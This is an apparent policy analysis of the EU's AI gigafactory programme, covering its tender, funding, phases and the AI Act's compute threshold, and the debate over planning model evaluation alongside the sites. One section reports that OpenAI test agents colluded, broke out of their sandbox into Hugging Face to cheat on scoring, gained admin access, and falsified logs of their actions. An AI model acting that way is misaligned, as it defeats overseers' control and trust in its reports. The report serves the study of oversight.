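# EU AI gigafactories and the oversight of publicly trained systemic-risk models

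## The gigafactory programme and the EU's threshold for systemic risk

AI gigafactories are large computing sites that the European Union wants private consortia to build on its territory, with public authorities among the first customers. At full size, each site is to have the computing power of at least 75,000 or 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia processor on which developers trained many of the leading AI models of 2023 and 2024. On 30 July 2026, the EU opened a tender for up to seven gigafactories.

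Developers could use a site of that size to train a model that comes under the strictest rules for general-purpose AI in the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, in force since 2024. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many kinds of task. The Act classes the most capable of them as posing "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on their developers. People who follow the programme disagree about whether Europe should prepare to test such models while it builds the sites, and about whether anybody will train one there at all. Both disagreements depend on how big the sites will be and when, how much of the money exists, and what regulators count when they decide whether a model is large.

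### From AI Factories to gigafactories

The gigafactories follow a smaller programme of public supercomputers and AI Factories under the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a public body in which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers. By April 2026, EuroHPC had procured 12 supercomputers, including Europe's first two exascale systems (at least 10^18 calculations a second), JUPITER in Germany and Alice Recoque in France (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Around these machines it oversees 19 AI Factories, centres that give start-ups and small firms free help with developing AI, and 13 "Antennas", which extend the service to places without a Factory of their own.

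In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe. This included a €20 billion fund to build gigafactories, and the Commission soon said it planned up to five. An informal call for potential builders that spring drew 76 expressions of interest, naming 60 possible sites in 16 member states. These were not binding, but in her State of the Union address that September von der Leyen called the private sector's response "overwhelming", in a passage that Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes at length. The planned number of sites then rose to seven, which Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* attributes to the strong interest in that first round.

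EuroHPC also needed a legal mandate, since its 2021 founding regulation did not cover gigafactories. Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150 of 16 January 2026 amended that regulation to add gigafactories and quantum technologies to EuroHPC's tasks. According to Open Future, the amendment allowed the EU and the states to contribute directly to a site. In the tender, they chose to buy computing time instead.

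That choice makes a gigafactory different in kind from an AI Factory. According to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), each site needs an investment of at least €4–5 billion. The consortium has to raise that money, put up the buildings, buy the chips and pay the running costs. Public bodies act as an "anchor customer", a large buyer that commits in advance to a share of the capacity so that banks and investors see some guaranteed income. The share that the EU and the states buy is the public access time. The consortium sells the rest to whoever will pay, within limits on who may use the site.

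The consortium can also choose hardware suppliers from Europe or "likeminded" countries, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure access to their products, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU information site. EuroHPC encourages bidders to use European-designed chips by the second phase if they judge the chips mature enough.

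### Two sizes and two phases

EuroHPC has split the tender into two lots. Lot 1 is for four medium-sized gigafactories and Lot 2 for three large ones. Each site starts small in Phase 1 and grows to full size in Phase 2.

| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Sites sought | 4 | 3 |
| Phase 1: minimum H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Phase 1: EU money per site | €100 million | €200 million |
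| Phase 2: minimum H100-equivalents in total | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Phase 2: further EU money per site, not yet budgeted | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Minimum power for computing at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW |

The H100-equivalent is a unit of performance. EuroHPC expects bidders to offer the newest processors on the market rather than H100s, which are several years old. Each of these newer processors counts as several H100s, so a site with 75,000 H100-equivalents will contain far fewer than 75,000 chips.

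EuroHPC JU estimates that JUPITER, the most powerful machine in the AI Factory network, has the capacity of around 24,000 H100s. A medium gigafactory has about the same capacity in Phase 1 and about three times as much at full size. A large one grows from less than twice JUPITER's capacity to about four times. If all seven sites go ahead at the minimum sizes, they will have a combined 220,000 H100-equivalents in Phase 1 and 600,000 after the expansion.

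These are minimums. A consortium can install as many chips as it likes in either phase, but it will get no extra EU money for exceeding the minimum.

EuroHPC allows a "site" to span several locations, in one country or across borders, provided that they run as a single operation and at least one location reaches 75,000 H100-equivalents. A large gigafactory can then reach its 100,000 by adding locations together. In EuroHPC's own example, a project with 75,000 in one member state and 50,000 in another would qualify for Lot 2. The split hardly matters to a customer running thousands of small jobs, but it matters a lot for training one very large model, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly. The relevant figure for such training is therefore the capacity of the largest single location rather than the combined total.

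The public buyers also get more than raw computing. EuroHPC sorts the services into three layers. Layer 1 is managed access to the hardware, for expert teams that bring their own software. Layer 2 adds ready-made tools for building and training models. Layer 3 consists of finished AI services, such as access to models the site already hosts, and is intended for public administrations and small companies. In the first contracts, half of the public access time at a medium site and 40% at a large one goes to Layer 3, with some room for adjustment. A substantial part of what the public buys in Phase 1 is therefore for using models rather than making them, though later contracts can change the mix.

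### How much of the €30 billion is firm

The programme is usually described as worth €30 billion. This includes up to €10 billion in public money and €20 billion that the Commission expects from private investors. The public money is split evenly between the EU and the participating states, because the states must at least match the EU's contribution.

Only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion is in an existing budget. That money is for Phase 1, with €100 million for each of four medium sites and €200 million for each of three large ones. The other €4 billion is for Phase 2 and would come from the EU's next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034, which the member states and the European Parliament are still negotiating. EuroHPC calls the €4 billion indicative, and its contracts will legally commit the EU only to Phase 1. Stan (2026) wrote in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in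 a €30bn bid*, on the day the tender opened, that about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed.

With the states' matching share, the firm public money comes to at least €2 billion, about a fifteenth of the headline figure. The states had not secured all of their half by the autumn. In November, EuroHPC gave bidders for the medium sites more time, saying that member states needed to finish their budget procedures and submit their commitments.

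The private €20 billion is the amount that investors are expected to contribute. It is different from the €20 billion figure from 2025, which was the planned size of the InvestAI fund.

The EU also caps its contribution in each phase at 17% of what the consortium spends on computing infrastructure, excluding buildings, general utilities and running costs. To get the full €200 million in Phase 1, a large site has to spend nearly €1.2 billion on computing. To get the full €1 billion over both phases, it has to spend about €5.9 billion, which is more than EuroHPC's rough estimate of €4–5 billion for a whole gigafactory, including buildings. A Lot 2 site built at around the estimated cost would therefore receive less than the maximum shown in the table.

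The consortium pays the whole cost until the site starts operating, though it has a public contract to show its lenders. EuroHPC and the states then pay for computing time in instalments over five years, with the first due when operations begin.

### Deadlines and bidders

EuroHPC first set 12 November 2026 as the closing date for both lots, then in October moved it to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that no bids had come in. This is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since companies tend to file tenders of this size just before the deadline, and the original deadline was still three weeks away. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) records that EuroHPC separated the lots on 5 November, keeping the 3 December deadline for the large sites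 and moving the one for the medium sites to 4 February 2027. Anyone who had already drafted or submitted a bid had to enter it again.

Eighteen member states have signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain as participants in Lot 2. Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland take part in Lot 1, with financial contributions from Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Sweden. France immediately announced that it would order €100 million of computing capacity from a site on French soil, which is exactly the matching amount a medium site needs for Phase 1.

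The deadline for the large sites passed two days before the date of this account, 5 December 2026, and EuroHPC does not seem to have published a count of the bids. In Germany, the contenders in August included Deutsche Telekom, Schwarz Digits (the technology arm of the retail group that owns Lidl) and the hosting company Ionos, according to Elektronikpraxis' *EU startet KI-Gigafactories* (2026). Ionos and Vodafone have now left the consortium led by the construction group Hochtief, according to Seyfferth's *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (2026), which cites a report in the newspaper Handelsblatt. On the day of the deadline, FinanzNachrichten.de's *Bericht* (2026) still described Hochtief's bid as planned.

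Spain's bid also ran into trouble in the autumn. The consortium brings together the state technology company SETT, Telefónica, the builder ACS, the bank Santander, the AI company Multiverse Computing and the Catalan government. In late September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) judged the bid far from meeting the EU's deadlines. A month later, Spain and Portugal had committed €200 million for Phase 1, the full match for a large site, but had still not reached an agreement with each other, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). For Phase 2, Spain had secured €50 million. The EU offers up to €800 million for that phase, and the states would have to match whatever the site draws, so nearly all of the national money for the expansion was still missing. In mid-November, the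 Catalan government nonetheless approved the sale of the land, more than 132,000 square metres on an industrial estate at Móra la Nova, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d'IA* (2026).

Another group, made up of Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton, announced a Nordic-Baltic bid in November (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Every Nordic and Baltic state in the purchasing agreement is on the Lot 1 list, so this bid is probably for a medium site and has until February.

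In its July launch statement, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC said it expected to choose the winners in early 2027. At that time, all bids were due in November. Early 2027 may still hold for the large sites, but bids for the medium sites are now due in February and outside experts will then rank them, so spring looks more likely for those.

Each winner then signs a framework contract and has at most 18 months to get the Phase 1 chips running and pass a technical audit. EuroHPC uses the term T0, or operational readiness, for the moment when the site is ready to start work. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target. A consortium that signed in January 2027 and took the full 18 months would meet that target, but one that signed in June would have until December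 2028.

Phase 2 has no date. EuroHPC can award the money for it only after 31 December 2027, and only if the EU has adopted its budget for 2028 to 2034 and set up a successor to EuroHPC, the annual budgets contain the funds, and the consortium has met its obligations under the first contract. Once the phase formally begins, the consortium has up to 12 months to install the remaining chips. Reaching full size before 2029 would require all these steps to go unusually smoothly, unless a consortium chooses to build ahead at its own expense.

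The EU has firm money only for Phase 1 of the programme, in which the minimums are 25,000 and 40,000. These are easy to overlook because almost every description of the programme gives the later figures of 75,000 and 100,000. If the next budget provides too little for expansion, a medium gigafactory could stay at the size of a machine that Europe already owns.

### Training compute and the figure of 10^25

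Chip counts and megawatts describe a gigafactory, but the AI Act applies to models. Regulators have settled on training compute to identify which models are large.

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the many billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts its training data well. Every adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making the model, and the unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with a decimal part. (The same letters sometimes stand for operations per second, which is a speed. Here they always mean a quantity.)

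For language models there is a simple estimate. Training data comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token through the model takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change each parameter takes about four more. With N parameters and D tokens, the training compute C is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, is a good example because Meta published the figures. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which agrees with the total Meta gave. One can also calculate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. This second method can be used to estimate the size of a model from the size of a gigafactory.

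Legislators like training compute as a measure for practical reasons. They care about whether a model is dangerous, but nobody can establish that before the model exists. Developers have to plan and pay for training compute in advance, so a rule based on it can take effect before release. Models trained with more compute have also, on the whole, been able to do more. And because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold keeps small firms and university groups outside the rule. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a similar case, but argues that compute should serve as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and should not by itself decide what the developer must do.

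The threshold's weakness is that the relation between training compute and ability keeps changing. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds are short-sighted for this reason. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which was competitive with leading American models of the time. The formula gives it only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters used for each token). That is a third of the EU's threshold and several times less than outside estimates for GPT-4, an older and by then weaker model. Developers have since also learned to improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, which adds nothing to its training compute.

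Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, which would take a computer doing 10^18 operations per second nearly four months. The total includes the main training run and later work to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning on special data or generating artificial data to train on.

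The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but it allows for exceptions in both directions. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that, exceptionally, it poses no such risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or reach to be equivalent, and a model like DeepSeek's V3 could come under the rules this way. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology changes. The threshold therefore marks where the burden of argument passes to the developer, and where duties to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents begin to apply by default, rather than where models become dangerous.

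Discussions of the gigafactories often mention a second figure, 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times the EU threshold and comes from US policy. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models above that size, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California used the same figure in SB 53, the frontier AI law its governor signed in September 2025. The figure has no legal meaning in the EU, where a model trained with 10^26 FLOP has the same status under Article 51 as one trained with 2 × 10^25. It is useful there only as a rough marker of whether a site could train a model comparable in size to the largest recent ones, or only one that exceeds the EU threshold.

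The threshold now covers many more models than it did at first. When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, by most estimates only a very few models were above 10^25 FLOP, including OpenAI's GPT-4. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30, from 12 developers. Earlier that year, it had projected that about ten models would be above 10^26 FLOP by 2026. Both figures are well over a year old, and the number of models above 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 must be considerably higher. Outsiders can't easily establish how much higher, because most of the leading developers no longer publish how much compute they use, and Epoch AI has to infer it from hardware, cost and performance.

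## The case for building computing power first under existing law

The European Commission's public case for the gigafactories is mainly about independence and speed. Oversight comes into it as something Europe already has. When the tender opened, the Commission promised that developers would build and run AI at the sites to EU standards of data protection, safety, security and ethics, as Shelton reported in *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own* (2026). The argument behind this runs roughly as follows:

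1. Europe depends on computing power that foreign companies own.
2. People without computing power cannot build advanced AI models, study them closely or influence how they develop.
3. The AI Act already binds anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, whether a company or a public body.
4. Another layer of checks would hold up sites that are already late.
5. The EU should therefore build now and supervise the models under the Act.

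This case is reconstructed from speeches, press releases and letters by several people, who argue at length about dependence but mostly take the points about the Act and delay for granted.

### The Dublin meeting and the envoy's blueprint

On 13 November 2026, the EU's national leaders discussed AI as a separate agenda item for the first time, at an informal meeting in Dublin. The two outside speakers were Arthur Mensch, who runs the French model developer Mistral AI, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and former Google researcher who warns of AI's dangers.

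Von der Leyen said afterwards that 37% of European companies already used AI and that Europe was creating more AI start-ups than the US, according to B.T.'s *Von der Leyen* (2026). She said Europe lacked large investment in microchips and computing power, and put the need at €500 billion or more. trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) describes this as money for computing power and top-level European models, from private investors and the next EU budget. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) links it to technological sovereignty more broadly. Von der Leyen also presented the seven gigafactories. Their €30 billion, which includes money not yet committed, is 6% of €500 billion.

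Emmanuel Macron, the French president, asked for faster decisions and said European AI companies should be able to find computing power, capital and customers in Europe. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, stressed supervision and said the EU would return to the subject in February 2027. Micheál Martin, the Irish prime minister, said Europe was in a strong position to write the necessary regulation. The leaders discussed safety, but von der Leyen's list of what Europe lacked was about hardware.

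On 30 November, Jim Hagemann Snabe gave von der Leyen a blueprint for industrial AI. Snabe is the EU's special envoy on the subject and chairs the supervisory board of Siemens. He had planned to report in March 2027 but did so early because the technology was moving so fast. He thinks Europe has 12 to 18 months to gain momentum, and he wants to raise its share of the world's AI computing capacity from under 5% to 15% by 2030, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026).

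The 15% is Snabe's recommendation, although some news reports call it an EU target. The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) describes the document containing it as non-binding, and the public can comment until 22 January 2027. In September, a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had already proposed reaching the same share by the same year, as Stanciuc reported in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026).

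Tripling Europe's share of the world's AI computing power is much harder than tripling its capacity. If everyone else also triples their capacity, Europe's share stays below 5%. If the world's total grows fourfold by 2030, Europe will need about twelve times its current capacity to triple its share. In July, Shelton reported a more modest EU hope of tripling data centre capacity within five to seven years. The same growth in AI computing would give Europe just under 14% of the world's total, even if the rest of the world stopped building.

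### How far the sites would reduce dependence

In a report to the European Parliament, the Commission warned that European businesses and authorities would keep relying on American AI providers if nothing changed. The main risks it saw for critical uses were foreign access to European data and interruptions to service. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, called access to gigafactory-scale computing a "strategic necessity". Von der Leyen said that if Europe had to rely on foreign AI, "our progress will be at the mercy of others". NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026) reports her remark alongside President Trump's restrictions on foreign access to advanced models and China's proposed export controls.

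The blueprint's figures support her. 凤凰网's *欧盟工业AI蓝图* (2026), a Chinese account of the blueprint, reports 59 notable American models in 2025, 35 Chinese ones and two from Europe, including the UK.

Europe depends on foreign suppliers, but the gigafactories would remove only part of that dependence. A steering note for the Dublin meeting listed reliance on foreign providers for computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026). The sites would give Europe more computing and cloud capacity of its own. They would probably still run on American chips, at least at first, and the US government could restrict the supply of the next generation of those chips.

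European companies also worry about who will own the sites. The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs, supports the programme. In a March letter to EuroHPC, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), it asked EuroHPC to reject any consortium in which a non-European hyperscaler (a giant cloud company) has a dominant or controlling position, and to give European users priority. Without such rules, it argued, Europe would spend billions on deepening the dependence it hoped to escape. The amended EuroHPC regulation already provides for restricting or excluding foreign companies where their participation would harm the EU's strategic interests or security. Governments may disagree about how strictly to apply this. Ireland, for example, hosts many American technology companies and wants Europe to stay open to them.

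### Building, studying and shaping models

In its July launch statement, EuroHPC JU promised that the gigafactories would enable "large-scale frontier AI training". Training an advanced model from scratch takes a very large number of chips, so Europe does need computing power, at least to build such models.

Researchers can study a model without the computing power needed to train one. They can test it on its developer's servers, if the developer lets them in, or download an openly released model and examine it with far fewer chips than its training required. A shortage of computing power mainly stops them from repeating a large training run with something changed to find out what caused a particular behaviour. Europe can also influence models without training any, because American companies that sell theirs in the EU have to comply with the AI Act wherever they trained them.

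Von der Leyen's position has moved. In September 2025 she said that "a European AI is crucial for our independence", as the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform records. A year later she told the European Parliament, "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology," and said Europe could still draw the greatest value from it. Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* (2026). Snabe similarly expects the winner to be the society that is best at putting AI to work. Yet in Dublin, two months after her speech, von der Leyen again listed European top models among the purposes of the €500 billion.

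Hospitals and manufacturers that want to run and adapt existing models also need computing power, so the sites could be worth building whether or not Europe needs to lead at the frontier. But if Europe can get most of the benefit without leading, there is less reason to hurry for the sake of training frontier models.

### What the Act covers

Supporters are right that the AI Act does not exempt public bodies simply for being public. It defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. If a ministry used public access time to train a systemic-risk model and then released the model, it would have the same kind of duties as OpenAI or Google.

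But those duties fall on the provider, and a company that only rents out chips is not a provider. The duties also apply less clearly to a model that its developer keeps for internal use than to one on sale.

Relying on the Act is in some tension with wanting lighter rules. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) reports that Snabe lists simpler rules among four ways to speed up progress. His appointment drew criticism over a possible conflict of interest. The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash* notes that it came weeks after Siemens had helped to weaken the Act, and that the Commission says it assessed the conflict but has not published its findings. Simplification need not affect the duties for systemic-risk models, but if it did, it would weaken the safeguard that supposedly makes further checks unnecessary.

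### Sites within reach of European authorities

The sovereignty argument also applies directly to safety. When a company trains a model in the United States, EU supervisors can demand documents, fine the company or restrict the model's sale in Europe, but they can't easily get access to the machines. If the site is in Germany or Spain, European courts have jurisdiction over the building, staff and records.

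A gigafactory operator knows how many chips each customer has used and for how long, so its records could show that a training run was approaching 10^25 FLOP before the customer reported it. Supervisors could also arrange to test a model at the site, so the developer would not have to send a copy elsewhere.

However, somebody has to write these powers into law or into the contracts. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compare where AI supply chain companies are headquartered with where they carry out their work, and conclude that neither headquarters nor operations in a country alone give its government control. For example, Vietnamese companies hold one of the supply chain positions they recorded, while Vietnam hosts four, including chip assembly and testing.

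A gigafactory could be in a similar situation, with foreign investors among its owners and a developer from outside the EU among its customers. European authorities could enter the building, but the people who decide what happens to the model might all be abroad. The developer can also copy the finished model's files to servers in another country. A European location therefore helps supervisors most during training and until the developer copies the model abroad.

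### Whether more checks would cause delay

The Commission has stressed speed from the start, writing in its *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025 that Europe must act with "ambition, speed and foresight". Snabe's window of 12 to 18 months closes between late November 2027 and the end of May 2028. The first gigafactories are unlikely to be open by then, so anyone who takes his estimate literally has good reason to resist anything that might delay them further.

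But the known delays have been about money. Stanciuc, in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (2026), blames a dispute between member states over competitiveness spending in the 2028–2034 budget. National budgets were also the reason for November's extension for the medium sites. The European AI Forum had warned in March that several countries had already adopted their 2026 budgets and would struggle to fund their contributions.

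The effect of an extra check would depend on when it applied. Requiring a consortium to get a safety licence before starting construction could well delay the site. Testing a finished model might delay that model's release but not the site, which must be running before there is anything to test. Even people who want faster progress don't regard every check as an obstacle. Snabe, for example, lists the certification of AI models as a way to speed up progress.

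### Who would enforce the law

The most serious problem with relying on existing law is that a legal duty doesn't create the people and tools to enforce it. The Act can require a provider to test whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. But the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, needs secure access to the model, enough computing power to run it and specialists who can repeat the tests to judge whether they were any good. Otherwise, it has to rely largely on what the provider reports.

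Supporters reasonably answer that the AI Office has time to grow. No gigafactory will open before 2028, and training a large model then takes months, so the office has about two years. It needs to grow anyway, because American and Chinese developers already offer models above the threshold in Europe, and a few more from the gigafactories would add little to its work. In the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a summary of her September speech, von der Leyen also says that Europe will never unlock AI's possibilities without addressing its risks, and the Commission pledges to keep working with like-minded partners on model evaluation, verification and early warning.

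That undertaking has no date or budget, whereas each consortium will have a contractual deadline and lenders to repay. From 2028, funding for supervisors will also depend on an EU budget that isn't final yet. The models already on the market make waiting harder to defend. If the AI Office can't examine them properly, it needs more people and better tools now, regardless of when the gigafactories open.

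## The case for planning evaluation together with the computing power

Several European think tanks want Europe to build large AI computing sites and to plan the testing of models at the same time. Taken together, their proposals would have the EU hire evaluators, reserve computing power for them and write their access to models into the contracts before the gigafactories open. Civil society groups, some of which doubt that such sites should be built at all, add that public money should come with conditions.

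None of these organisations seems to have published the whole package as one demand, and they agree more about timing than about what they want to protect.

### Who makes the case

Much of the argument comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. In *AI Preparedness*, it recommends twenty policies that it expects to help Europe however AI develops. In its most extreme scenario, AI systems automate AI research, and Europe would not have time to build up its capacity to act, which "must already be in place". The think tank's most urgent recommendations include funding safety research and hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay.

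The Centre for European Policy Studies is sceptical of any race to the frontier. But in *The EU's (giga)factory strategy needs a Goldilocks approach* (2025), it insists that AI factories "must include technical work on AI safety" and suggests steering the gigafactories towards research on safety and reliability.

At the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, von der Leyen said that independent scientists who evaluate AI would "need public funding and access to the best supercomputers". In *Compute for Good*, Bas and Acelas (2024) quote her and propose to provide that access by giving the AI Office a budget of computing time, mostly to pass on to academics and outside evaluators. They wrote for the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which works on global risks in Spanish-speaking countries.

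Civil society groups mostly propose other conditions. AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024) calls for accountability, climate and labour conditions on public funding and on access to land, water and energy. Social Europe's *Europe's AI revolution runs on public infrastructure* calls for developers to contribute to the cost of expanding the electricity grid. A gigafactory could meet all these conditions and still host a dangerous, untested model. The groups agree that public funders may set terms, but they do not necessarily support the terms that safety researchers want.

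The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, came closer to proposing a safety condition in its comments on a planned US programme of public computing, which recommended extra review for users who ask for larger amounts of computing power. At a gigafactory, such a rule would require a customer planning a very large training run to answer questions beforehand, but would not affect a small company adapting an existing model.

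### How long evaluators take to prepare

A secure site may take longer to prepare than anything else evaluators need. Bas and Acelas expect protecting advanced models from capable attackers would require a physically isolated facility, hardware that keeps a model encrypted while it runs and an experienced security team. The Centre for Future Generations warns that a high-security data centre takes years to build.

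In July 2026, the European Commission announced a call to establish an EU evaluation capacity that covers cybersecurity. The Commission expects it to be operational in 2027, roughly three years after the AI Act came into force. That would still be before the first gigafactory opens, but a one-year delay could use up most of the time between the two.

Some people who worry about AI's dangers argue that technical preparation doesn't have to come first. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, points out that the EU passed the AI Act before defining every technical threshold and set up the AI Office afterwards. Governments likewise agreed to protect the ozone layer before working out detailed controls. The memo favours an international inspection body over a joint research laboratory.

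This reply works well for rules, since officials can add detail to them later, but less well for buildings and staff. A consortium can't easily turn a finished commercial data centre into an isolated facility, and the AI Office can't recruit a team in the weeks between the end of training and a model's release. In *Advanced AI technical state of play*, the Centre for Future Generations suggests that the AI Office forecast its staffing needs from trends in training compute and hire accordingly.

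### Harm before release

A test just before release can keep a dangerous model from the public, but it comes too late to prevent theft during training. A thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run it without the developer's safeguards. The developer's staff can also misuse the model before release, or the model itself can cause damage while they are testing it.

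This last possibility became much less hypothetical in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several models to measure how well they could exploit software flaws. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

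Many of these agents had been stuck on tasks that turned out to be impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored, so they could cheat. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway.

OpenAI first described one of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach as "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said that the model mainly responsible was for internal research and that the company had never intended to release it. Oversight that began at release would therefore never have covered this model. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

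The incident is strong evidence that harm can arise before release, but weaker evidence that more evaluation would prevent it. OpenAI had skilled evaluators, plenty of computing power and full access to its models, yet the attack began during one of its own evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that on-call staff saw no need to stop the evaluation. Evaluators at a gigafactory would need properly isolated machines, live monitoring and someone with the authority and willingness to halt a run.

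They would also need records they could trust. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only in small tests. Two months before the attack, the AI governance non-profit The Future Society had proposed a partial remedy in *Future-Proofing EU AI Gigafactories* (2026), which recommends hardware that produces cryptographic evidence of which model and software are running and whether anyone has altered them.

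The investigation also shows how much outside evaluators depend on a company's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days, at its invitation. OpenAI chose the period they would cover, they could not run the main model themselves, and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope. They thanked OpenAI for its openness, but disclosed that in some drafting and editing decisions they had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. An evaluator with a contractual right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

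Such a right could also avoid a legal dispute. Euronews reported in July 2026 that technology companies contest whether the EU's rules apply before a model reaches the market. Leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have preferred testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no regulatory power. A customer that had agreed to evaluation in its contract could not refuse it on the ground that its model was unreleased.

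Testing before release is even more important when a developer intends to publish the weights, because it can correct later versions but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Bargaining power before and after the contracts

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes three ways governments can use computing power in AI policy: to see what developers are doing, to direct resources towards beneficial uses and to enforce restrictions. European governments have few such opportunities at private data centres unless they legislate. At a gigafactory, they can also set terms as buyers.

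The consortia have reason to consider evaluation duties before they sign. Open Future reads the tender as implying that European demand alone may not make the sites commercially viable at first, so a guaranteed public customer is valuable. After signing, a consortium can refuse a new duty or charge extra for it. *The AI Gigafactory*, in *Internet Policy Review*, makes the related point that contracts with the private co-financers will govern the sites.

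For the large sites, much of this opportunity has passed. Bidding has closed on the published terms, and procurement law makes it hard to add major conditions without reopening the competition. EuroHPC has a little more room to add conditions for the medium sites, which are still open to bids. Anyone who wants to add to whatever the tender already provides on evaluation has little time left.

The EU keeps some bargaining power after signing, though. It could attach new conditions to the uncommitted money for Phase 2 if the consortia still want public help to expand.

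California has shown that a legislature can address computing power and oversight together. According to Lawfare, its frontier AI law, SB 53, began as a bill with only two provisions, one of which proposed a public computing reserve called CalCompute.

### From a CERN for AI to a computing fund

The most ambitious proposals are named after CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen also promised that the gigafactories would, like CERN, be open to the best talents (reproduced in IEU Monitoring, 2025). But CERN employs scientists and runs a shared research programme, whereas a gigafactory mainly sells computing services.

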